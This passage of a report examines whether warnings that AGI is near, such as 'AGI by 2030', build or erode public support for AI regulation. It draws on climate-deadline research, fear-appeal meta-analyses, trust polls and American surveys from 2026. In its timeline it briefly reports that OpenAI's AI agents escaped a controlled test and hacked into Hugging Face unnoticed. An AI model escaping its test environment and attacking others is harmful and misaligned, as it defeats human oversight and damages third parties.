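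The averages may slightly misstate the effects. Vlasceanu and colleagues excluded 29% of the 83,927 people who finished the study for failing attention checks or a practice task. One check came after the interventions, so the exclusions could have made the groups less comparable. Starting levels were also high, at 85.7 out of 100 for belief and 72.2 for policy support. Belief showed clear signs of a ceiling effect, but policy support barely changed even though it had more room to rise.

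Appeals to emotion may raise support for climate policy more than messages that make the threat seem close. In experiments by Zhang, Xu and McCauley (2025), a writing task made people more anxious about the environment than messages about local effects did, and people who were more anxious supported climate policy more. As in the surveys, though, the people who became anxious may have cared more to begin with.

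### How far the climate findings apply to AI

The distance intervention could cite hurricanes that had already killed people. No message about AGI can do the same, because AGI in the usual sense has not yet harmed anyone. Campaigners can cite smaller incidents, as Engagious' August script did with the attack on Hugging Face, but AGI's arrival date is still a forecast, which people can choose not to believe. Climate messages can mostly make the threat feel close by showing people what is already happening, so the modest gains from the climate interventions are probably larger than a date alone would achieve for AI.

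Climate change and AGI also differ in how much experts agree. In one of the tournament's interventions, people were accurately told that 99% of climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity. AI researchers agree much less about when machines will match people, and their collective estimate shifts by decades when the question is reworded. If a near date works largely by making a danger seem certain, as the Australian experiment suggests, it would lose most of its effect when experts dispute it. The departure-date experiment is a better guide for AGI than the rest of the climate research because its readers also had to take a specific year on trust.

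AI messages may be more effective than climate messages because support for slowing AI did not follow political lines in 2023, and people with less settled views may be easier to move in either direction. Americans had taken sides on climate change long before 2016, and the departure dates had their clearest effect on the more doubtful side. A distant date for AI is probably less likely to appeal especially to conservatives, because doubt about AI forecasts is not yet tied to party. If AI regulation becomes a partisan issue, the climate results will become a better guide.

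The policies also differ. The tournament asked people to support higher taxes on fuel, flights and meat, which they would pay themselves. Safety tests would mostly cost AI companies, so a message in favor of them has less public resistance to overcome. Even large cuts in emissions would only have delayed New York's departure date by 20 to 25 years, whereas a government could in principle still stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI system.

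## Climate messages about catastrophe and deadlines

Climate campaigners disagree about how frightening a message should be and whether it should set a deadline. Some worry that dire warnings push people into denial, and others worry that they make people give up. The same worries apply to AI, because "AGI by 2030" often reaches the public as a frightening claim with a date attached.

The same text may also rouse one audience and put off another, as the gloomy message in the 63-country tournament did.

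### Disbelief and faith in a fair world

*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) provides the best-known evidence that dire warnings cause disbelief. It proposes that many people deeply believe the world is just, orderly and stable. A warning that climate change will ruin innocent people's lives threatens that belief, and people can protect it by deciding that the warning is false or exaggerated. If this is right, people who believe most strongly in a just world should reject dire warnings most strongly.

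In the first of two experiments, Feinberg and Willer measured how sceptical 97 Berkeley undergraduates were about global warming and how strongly they believed in a just world, based on their agreement with statements such as "people get what they deserve". The students then read a news article that opened with the same facts from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology that cuts emissions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* reports that readers of the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, particularly those who believed strongly in a just world. Among readers of the hopeful ending, those with a strong belief in a just world became less sceptical.

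The two endings differed in tone, and only one offered a remedy. The students who became more sceptical may have been reacting to the horror or to the lack of a remedy. Feinberg and Willer concluded that fear is most likely to backfire when the message offers no clear solution.

In the second experiment, researchers tried to change people's belief in a just world. According to Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 online volunteers unscrambled sentences saying either that justice will prevail or that it often will not. They all then watched two campaign videos, one showing a train speeding towards a small girl and the other showing anxious children imitating a ticking clock. Those whose sentences said that justice will prevail were 29% more sceptical about climate change than the other group and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

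Everyone saw the frightening videos, so this experiment cannot show that the videos caused scepticism, only that the two sets of sentences led to different reactions. Psychologists have also had trouble replicating many experiments that use such sentences to put an idea in people's minds.

Both samples were very small. With about 48 people per article, the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 standard deviations or more, several times larger than most effects of messages in this field. The second could reliably detect only differences of about 0.83 or more. Testing Feinberg and Willer's claim that the effect depends on belief in a just world takes an even larger sample, because it requires comparing one difference with another.

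Both of them later joined an attempt to repeat the work, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). The team calls the original experiments underpowered, notes that public opinion on climate change has shifted since, and proposes several replications with 6,860 people in total. Even a quarter of that sample, split into two groups, would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations. The preprint's summary gives no results, so the just-world explanation remains plausible but has little evidence behind it.

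Other experiments suggest the opposite. In one large experiment, a threatening climate message made people see more risk and strengthened their intentions to take part in activism. That result is provisional, because Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues thought findings about emotional appeals needed checking and set out to repeat the experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI offer a firmer comparison. Headlines about extinction made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas a general tendency to reject dire warnings would have made them less likely to.

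Campaigners do not always need to persuade the people who may still reject the message. Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund, the charity that made the two videos, told Kaplan that strong messages help to mobilise people who already agree. He said the fund would consider the findings if it were running a $50 million campaign to win over sceptics.

### Fear and the belief that action can work

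Giving up is a different reaction from disbelief. Researchers usually explain it with the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. The model applies to fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it.

In the model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they pay no further attention. If it frightens them, they go on to judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People who believe both try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If they doubt one or the other, they try to control their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a study of college students, lists ways they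 do this, including avoiding the subject, playing down the danger and rejecting the message.

In this model, a person who feels helpless about a danger can come to deny it, because denial is one way to stop being afraid. Survey respondents who dismiss AGI forecasts therefore did not necessarily find them absurd. Some may have found them frightening and felt unable to do anything about them.

A near date could affect both parts of the model. It makes the threat more personal, since a 70-year-old may well be alive in 2030 but probably not in 2060. It also leaves less time to pass a law, which could make regulation seem futile. The model therefore predicts that "AGI by 2030" will raise support for safety tests among people who think the tests could be ready in time, and lead to avoidance or denial among people who do not.

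Self-efficacy matters less in a poll than in a health campaign, because telling a pollster you support a rule takes no skill or effort. The main question is whether the rule would work. Self-efficacy becomes important when campaigners ask people to write to a representative or change their vote, because many will doubt that one letter or vote makes any difference.

### What the fear-appeal experiments found

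Witte's model implies that frightening people without offering a remedy is ineffective or counterproductive. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this in a meta-analysis of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, compared with a weaker message or none.

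Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether fear appeals backfire if they do not reassure people that the action works or that they can do it. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, but the data did support the weaker claim that appeals without this reassurance have less effect.

The meta-analysis also tested the idea that too much fear makes people turn away, using only studies that compared at least three levels of fear. It did not support this idea, which underlies Janet Yang's suggestion that the 2020 date in the departure-date experiment was "too fear-inducing." It found only partial support for the opposite theory, that each increase in fear adds to the effect, so more fear was not clearly better either.

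A later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), shows which kind of reassurance helps. It sorts 158 comparisons, with 19,736 participants, by what each message said about the remedy. The effects in the table are in standard deviations.

| What the fear appeal said | Comparisons | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action works | 81 | 10,254 | 0.35 |
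| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 8,171 | 0.18 |
| The action may not work | 17 | 1,311 | 0.23 |
| You can do it | 44 | 6,336 | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether you can | 104 | 12,825 | 0.31 |
| It is hard to do | 10 | 575 | 0.09 |

Messages that said the recommended action works had about twice the effect of messages that didn't. Telling people they were able to take the action made no detectable difference. This suggests that a warning about AI should explain how safety tests would prevent the harm, and that encouraging people to believe in their own influence would add little. But the comparison is mostly between studies, which may have differed in other ways. Only 15 of the 84 manuscripts varied such reassurance within a single experiment.

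The third row of the table seems to contradict Witte's model, since people who read that the remedy may fail still moved in the recommended direction. But most of these messages probably raised only mild doubt. One warned that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom, which is far from saying that nothing can be done. A message that AI safety tests are hopeless would test the model more severely.

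A message can also say that a remedy works without convincing people. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues of interventions that warned people of a risk. Interventions that raised belief both that the remedy worked and that people could carry it out had an effect 0.98 standard deviations larger than those that raised neither belief, though this estimate comes from only seven comparisons. Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" packet may have weakened belief in a remedy, since its readers became less confident that testing could make AI safe.

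*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute in which critics such as Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. A 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, based on eight comparisons, found an effect on behaviour of 0.11, which was not statistically significant. Strong fear appeals did better when the message also conveyed that the recommended action works and that people are able to take it. Both sides therefore agree that a remedy helps, but they disagree about how much fear achieves without one.

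The 0.29 figure is almost certainly too high for a campaign on AI regulation. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's sample concerned health, and most asked people to protect themselves. Women made up 74% of the average sample, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work better on audiences with more women.

The category closest to AI policy, concerns about the environment or society, had an effect of only 0.06, or about three percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. It covers 11 comparisons with 2,228 people, too few to support the paper's narrow interval of 0.02 to 0.11. Even if the groups were equal in size, a sample that small would give an interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.14, so the true effect could be zero. For comparison, the one-sided article on AI risks raised support for federal regulation by about 0.12.

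The 2015 meta-analysis also found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than something they have to keep doing. AI warnings may therefore be better at getting people to sign a petition than to follow a bill through a legislature for two years. Messages in 89 of the 248 samples mentioned death, but the analysis found no support for three predictions about when mentioning it would help or hurt. Those messages were about the reader's own death, so this result is weak evidence of how people react to warnings of human extinction.

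### Climate fatalism and doomism

Fear-appeal experiments mostly infer helplessness from what people do after reading a message, but other researchers have asked about it directly. *Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) reports, using survey data from many countries, that people who believe climate change cannot be stopped were less inclined to change their behaviour and less willing to pay to address the problem.

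Fatalism would produce that pattern, but it can arise in other ways. Someone who does not want to pay higher taxes has a motive to decide that paying is pointless. Someone who thinks the climate is changing for natural reasons may also call the change unstoppable, but is closer to a disbeliever than a fatalist. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations or show that frightening messages caused the fatalism.

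In a more recent American survey about the end of the world in general, nearly one in three participants expected it within their lifetime, according to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. Participants also rated the severity of an assigned global risk, which was economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They then said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as spending a massive share of the national budget or imposing martial law.

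UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who believed the end was near and that humans were causing it saw more risk and supported more extreme action. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less supportive of prevention.

This is some of the closest evidence available on whether people who think a catastrophe is near are more likely to support drastic measures, although the catastrophe was not AGI. It fits Witte's model, since humans might be able to prevent a danger they cause. But the religious groups most inclined to attribute the apocalypse to divine forces also tended to view it more positively, so they may have opposed prevention because they did not dread the end rather than because they felt helpless. The first group may also contain more anxious people.

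Public support for regulation may therefore depend less on when people expect AGI than on whether they see it as something companies choose to build or as something that will come whatever anyone does. Sentences about AI often include both "inevitable" and "soon", so a survey that varied only "soon" would not measure the effect of "inevitable", which is the more discouraging word.

Climate writers use "doomism" for the belief that catastrophe is certain, and often for the messages that spread it. Some members of the tournament's team argued on the environmental website Resilience that such messages can paralyse people, and cited their results as evidence. Their results support this only in part, because the gloomy message reduced tree planting but increased sharing.

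### "Twelve years left"

In October 2018, the IPCC reported on what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C. In most of the scenarios that met this limit, global emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. Journalists turned this into a 12-year deadline to prevent a climate catastrophe. In January 2019, the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said she did not mean this literally.

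Warming rises roughly in line with total emissions, so every further tonne makes things a little worse, whether it is emitted before or after 2030. The IPCC had described how fast emissions must fall to meet one target, but the slogan suggested that action would be useless after a certain point.

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues argue in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019) that the IPCC report opened the way for deadline rhetoric and that the panel should openly challenge the deadline's credibility. Critics of deadlines more generally worry about how people will react if the date passes and life goes on. Some may conclude that the scientists were crying wolf and lose trust in them. Others may still believe the deadline was real and become fatalistic, concluding that it is now too late to do anything.

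Defenders of deadlines point out that delay does harm, because the world can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before passing a given temperature. A date also lets voters check whether a government has kept its promises, which "as soon as possible" does not. And a deadline gives people some hope, because "12 years left" also means there are 12 years in which to act.

Both sides offer arguments, not findings. Research for this report found no experiment that gave people the same climate message with and without a deadline. The closest evidence comes from the tournament's letter-writing exercise set in 2030 and the departure-date experiment. The exercise's effect may have come from the act of writing rather than the 2030 date. The dates in the departure-date experiment marked when a change would arrive, not when people had to act.

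A real test would assign people to read "governments must act by 2030", "governments must act soon" or no message, then ask which policies they support and whether they think there is still time to act. To study the critics' main concern, researchers would also have to survey the same people again after 2030.

Unlike a climate deadline, an AGI forecast predicts when an event will happen without including what people can do before then. "AGI by 2030" becomes a deadline only if the speaker adds that safety rules must be in place first. The fear-appeal research suggests that this addition would help if speakers also gave a believable account of how the rules would work. Without that account, people could just as easily conclude that time has run out.

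### When a forecast date passes

A speaker who gives a date can also be proved wrong. In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is reliable. Reliable forecasters get 70% of their dated predictions right, and unreliable ones get 10%. After one failed prediction, the listener should lower the 50% to 25%, and after a second, to 10%. If the first prediction had come true, the listener should have raised it to about 88%.

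Someone who warns that AGI will arrive by a certain year can lose trust with each year that passes without it. If the warning is right, the gain in trust comes only when AGI arrives, too late to help pass rules that were needed beforehand. Forecasters can reduce this problem by also making dated predictions about smaller steps, such as the length of software task a model will complete by the end of the year. They can also state a probability, since "a 30% chance by 2030" is not refuted if AGI hasn't arrived by then, though listeners may well remember only the year.

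The public may also lose trust in the wrong people. Journalists and politicians made the climate deadline sound absolute, but the public attributed it to the IPCC. If people decide in the 2030s that the scientists exaggerated, they will blame the panel for a claim it did not make. AI researchers face the same risk when headlines turn their cautious estimates into a fixed year.

Research on fear appeals provides little evidence on how much the speaker matters. Tannenbaum and colleagues organised their review around the message, the recommended behaviour and the audience, and tested no theory about the source of the warning. Both articles in Feinberg and Willer's study opened with the same UN figures, so that source did not vary. This gap matters more for AI than for health campaigns because, unlike doctors who warn about smoking, some of the people who warn about AI also sell it.

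## Whether people see AI warnings as hype or feel unable to act

Warnings that AGI is near could reduce support for regulation if people dismiss them as hype that serves AI companies, or if they believe them and conclude that nobody can do anything. Pollsters have often asked about trust in AI companies, but no poll found for this report measured whether people think the warnings are sincere or think it is already too late for regulation to work.

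### The argument that AGI forecasts serve the industry

*AGI Hype*, a post on an online forum, makes the argument by comparing four cases. Policymakers can focus on AGI or on narrow AI (tools for specific tasks), and AGI either arrives or doesn't. If it arrives, the author thinks nobody can say how AI companies will fare. If it doesn't, rules for narrow AI would limit the companies' power, while rules for AGI would let them profit from ordinary AI with little oversight. The companies therefore do best if policymakers worry about AGI, whether or not anyone can build it.

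This assumes that rules aimed at AGI would hardly affect existing products, which is doubtful. A law that required safety tests for the most powerful models would cost their developers money even if AGI never came. The author also worries that AGI distracts from issues such as copyright and the concentration of power. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this among the public, though policymakers have less time and may react differently.

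A commenter on the post replied that dishonest people may well have a motive to predict AGI, but still believed it was imminent. The author accepted that the forecast could be right and objected only to taking the companies' word for it.

A self-interested forecast should change a listener's estimate less than a warning from someone with a lot to lose, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. A chief executive who profits from forecasting AGI by then would do so 90% of the time if it were really that close and 80% of the time if it were not, so hearing the forecast should raise the listener's estimate only to about 33%. An employee with a lot to lose would speak out 50% of the time if AGI were that close and 10% of the time if it were not, so hearing the employee's warning instead should raise the estimate from 30% to about 68%.

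The chief executive's forecast provides almost no evidence that AGI is near, but it gives listeners no reason to think AGI is less likely than they did before. A backlash against hype, in which the forecast makes people more doubtful about AGI, would go further than this reasoning justifies. It might still happen, but no experiment found for this report has tested for it by attributing the same AGI date to different speakers.

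Company heads also accuse one another of hype. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, its cybersecurity model, saying it was too powerful for wider release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, and OpenAI soon restricted a security tool of its own. The article suggests that such warnings may be turning the public against AI, which would make them poor advertising to customers even if they impress investors. It offers no data linking the warnings to public opinion.

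### Trust in AI companies

Well before ChatGPT, many Americans doubted that technology companies would manage AI in the public's interest. Zhang and Dafoe (2020) reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that in 2018, 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the companies to do so, compared with 26% for the federal government.

Later pollsters worded their questions differently, so the answers do not form a trend. In July 2023, 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. In December 2025, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Groups that favour stricter rules commissioned both polls. But in a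 Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% of 1,277 respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

None of these questions measures whether people think the warnings are sincere. Someone can doubt that Altman will regulate himself and still believe him when he says AI is dangerous, or trust the companies to behave well and still think their forecasts are inflated.

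The Reuters/Ipsos poll gives indirect evidence. In it, 69% of respondents had followed news of major AI companies calling for a slowdown, and 55% said a slowdown would be good, while 13% said it would be bad. Many people therefore agreed with the companies' message even though they doubted the companies. They may well have already favored slowing AI, since most Americans in the 2023 AIMS survey supported regulation that does so.

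Distrust of companies could even raise support for regulation. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2015 study that suggests people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than major companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports on a survey of 2,051 adults, links doubt that companies will manage AI responsibly to a wider call for government restrictions. In Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say" but takes the danger seriously and demands strict regulation.

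A person like Greer could therefore hear "AGI by 2030" from a chief executive, disbelieve the date and still want tougher rules. A survey experiment that measured only support for regulation would not detect the loss of trust.

### A researcher who resigned

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely fear it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt". The Polish news site Interia reports that some commentators were not convinced by the denial.

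The timing of his departure counts against the accusation. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have earned any Anthropic shares. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he would gain if his warning made AI companies look more valuable, but he also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility, which is an unlikely way to promote it.

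Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Since he still works at Anthropic, his agreement is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, which cost Coxon money.

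Sincere people can also be wrong about dates. Coxon said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety and was worried about the industry's direction. He also claimed that executives understate their fears in public, which would be the opposite of hype, but outsiders cannot check what executives say in private.

His post, a warning with a near date, had more than 115 million views. No poll found for this report asked people what they thought of his motives.

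### Trump's "hoax" posts

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Two days later, President Trump repeatedly called fears that AI could wipe out humanity a hoax and declared himself "the Hoax Buster", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026).

Indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'* quotes a post in which Trump blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for what he called a hoax. He also asked why the heads of AI companies would want regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*. That question resembles the hype argument, which is also about what the companies stand to gain. His claim about who was behind the warnings fits the facts poorly, because the loudest warnings came from the companies themselves. Interia reports that both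 Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted action on AI.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, tried to explain to reporters what Trump meant by "hoax". He described a familiar cycle in which the media predict that everyone will be dead in ten years, and said Trump meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Johnson was disputing the date as well as the catastrophe, which he could not have done in quite the same way if the warning had no date.

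Trump later wrote that the people who now warn about AI are the same ones who said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming", according to Truthout's *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears*. Critics of climate deadlines had worried that people would stop trusting scientists once a deadline passed, but Trump used the twelve-year slogan against a different warning, from mostly different people, several years before the twelve years were up. A warning with a deadline can evidently be easy for opponents to attack even before the deadline passes, though this example doesn't show whether Trump's posts persuaded anyone.

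### Whether dismissal follows party

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, another forum post, warns that opinion on AI could divide as it did on climate change, where much of the public grew more sceptical while the experts converged. It argues that overstating one's certainty makes this worse, because listeners can then dismiss the speaker as a crank. The post argues from experience and offers no data on AI.

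It does include an anecdote about a friend of the author who worked in machine learning. The friend accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, but thought it was about 30 years away, if it came at all, and not yet worth discussing. A convincing case that advanced AI is near would remove that objection, but nobody knows how many members of the public share it.

Polls show that Democrats have overtaken Republicans in worry about AI. In May 2023, Trump voters were more worried than Biden voters, according to The Messenger's *Poll*. By April 2025, Democrats were slightly more worried than Republicans, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). The gap was clear in early 2026, both in an NBC News poll that Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) covers and in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).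 It remained after Trump's posts, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Worried about AI | 60% (Biden voters) | 70% (Trump voters) | The Messenger |
| April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | Eichen and colleagues |
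| April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | Eichen and colleagues |
| February–March 2026 | Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% | Newsmax |
| February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| October 2026 | High risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

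The unadjusted gap between Democrats and Republicans on regulation was 12 points. Eichen and colleagues conclude that the two parties are "of one mind" because party had no significant effect once they adjusted for other characteristics, including ideology. But most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the party difference.

The polls don't establish that Trump's posts caused the 16-point gap on extinction in October, because the pollsters worded their questions differently and the gap in general attitudes was already 23 points in the spring. Party differences did seem smaller in September, when Interia reported little difference between Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters in a Politico poll on the same danger. The CBS survey of 16 to 18 September also found that views of AI did not closely follow party.

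Most Republicans have not adopted the president's position. In October, about half still said that AI was developing too fast, and most agreed that keeping it under human control was important. In the Politico poll, only 7% of Americans saw no risk of extinction from AI, and another 15% saw a very small risk.

People's opinions of Trump could widen the gap. In the Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have handled AI regulation better than he had. That 65-point party gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas tested. If people come to see AI warnings as a dispute between Trump and his opponents, many may choose a side without considering the forecast.

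### Whether people feel they can influence AI

People who feel powerless over AI may still think regulation can work. For example, someone with no say in whether their employer buys an AI system may believe that a law could restrict it. Feeling powerless may even make people want such a law, because they cannot protect themselves on their own.

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in the Los Angeles Times article, comes closest to expressing fatalism. He expects self-driving trucks to take his job and says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He adds that AI is "going to evolve". But he was talking about his own influence, and the article does not report whether he thinks the government could do anything.

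Confidence in government is a better guide to whether people think rules would work. According to Axios, a 2023 study by the consultancy KPMG found that 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain, compared with 86% in China. Many people apparently want rules that they doubt their government can get right. Doubt about a remedy may therefore reduce support in polls less than the fear model suggests, perhaps because agreeing requires nothing of respondents.

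The Annenberg survey is more direct evidence against widespread resignation. Of the people who expected AI's impact on the country to be "very negative", 83% said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those who expected a "very positive" impact. If pessimism usually made people give up, the most pessimistic should have been less interested in regulation. But "too little" describes what the government has already done, so people who think it is now too late to act could give the same answer.

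Most people in the CBS survey seemed to want AI to continue, but more slowly. Very few wanted to stop it completely, and this doesn't seem to reflect resignation, because respondents also thought that the United States needs AI to compete with China and that it could bring medical breakthroughs.

There is better evidence that executives see AI as inevitable than that the public does. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* quotes an Axios reporter who found that executives at several leading AI companies see AI as "just as inevitable as the rise of the internet". If the public came to believe this, they might be less likely to support limits. Research for this report found no experiment that tested whether telling people AI is inevitable changes their support for regulation.

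### The petition experiment

Battiston and colleagues tested whether political messages about AI make people more willing to act. Their main finding was that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which sounds like evidence of fatalism.

They surveyed their 11,418 participants in October and early November 2024. A control group of 3,304 read no statement. The others read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician with no party label:

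- The optimistic speech predicted more jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote automation and AI.
- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced speech described both possibilities and promised to do both.

Readers had to correctly answer questions about their speech before continuing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, chose preferred policies from a list of nine, and said whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the speeches. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

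| Speech | Want politicians to intervene (percentage points, against control) | Willing to sign any petition (percentage points, against control) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The optimistic and balanced speeches reduced willingness to sign. The pessimistic speech, which most resembles a warning, had no detectable effect. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of about 3.4, so it could have discouraged a few people, but not many. In the paper, "politicising AI" means having a politician talk about it, and the experiment did not test what happens when one party's leader calls the danger a hoax.

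Fatalism explains these results poorly. People who read that AI would make their future worse should have been the most fatalistic, but they were the most likely to want politicians to intervene. The optimistic speech mainly reduced signatures for the pessimistic petition, probably because it reassured people, while the balanced speech mainly reduced signatures for the optimistic petition. The fall in willingness to sign came mostly from people who had no clear opinion beforehand and may have become less sure which petition to support.

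The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points but did not make people noticeably more willing to sign. Some readers may have felt that one signature would change nothing (low self-efficacy). Others may have been reassured by the politician's promise to protect workers. Battiston and colleagues describe no question about whether participants thought signing would make a difference, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

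The same gap between alarm and support appears for specific policies. Among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check, the pessimistic speech raised support for constraining big technology companies (through stronger regulation or breaking them up) by 2.5 points, and the optimistic speech raised it by 2.4. Hearing a politician discuss AI seems to have affected support for these policies more than hearing that AI was dangerous.

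Willingness to sign is also a poor measure of action. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign the petition, but only about 3% signed it on Change.org. The researchers could not match those signatures to the speeches, so they could not measure whether a speech changed what people did.

They questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no lasting effect on policy preferences. If those people were evenly divided among the four groups, the follow-up could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, which is slightly larger than the pessimistic speech's original effect. Some of that effect could therefore have remained undetected.

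## American polls before and after the warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026, warnings about powerful AI reached most of the United States, whereas a message in an experiment reaches a few thousand people for a few minutes. Pollsters were busy ahead of the midterm elections of 3 November, and their surveys recorded what Americans thought before and after the warnings. These surveys had no control group, because nobody could randomly assign some Americans to miss the news.

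### The order of events

- In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, at first without either company knowing. OpenAI disclosed this over the summer.
- In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers fear it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade.
- On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace of development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.
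- On 14 September, President Trump called the fears a hoax.
- By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.
- On 29 September, Trump met AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.
- On 3 November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress.

Only Coxon's warning plainly named a near date for catastrophe. Amodei's was about pace. He argued, according to Interia, that companies are developing AI too fast to understand how it works. Evan Hubinger's estimate combined a date with a likelihood and an outcome. Anyone who followed the news in those weeks heard all these warnings together, along with reports of a real hack.

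The warnings also came from people who rarely agree. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a slowdown. Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a pause with China's president, Xi Jinping. Steve Bannon agreed that the talks mattered as much as Cold War arms negotiations, though he wanted to begin with sanctions on China. An experiment that attributes a forecast to unnamed experts does not reproduce this range of speakers.

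### The main surveys

The Pew Research Center ran the last large survey of Americans before the September warnings, in June. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares it with four other surveys that recruited their respondents at random. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports the late-September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the broadcaster's October poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos, and The Straits Times' *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war* covers a poll taken in the week after the election.

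| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
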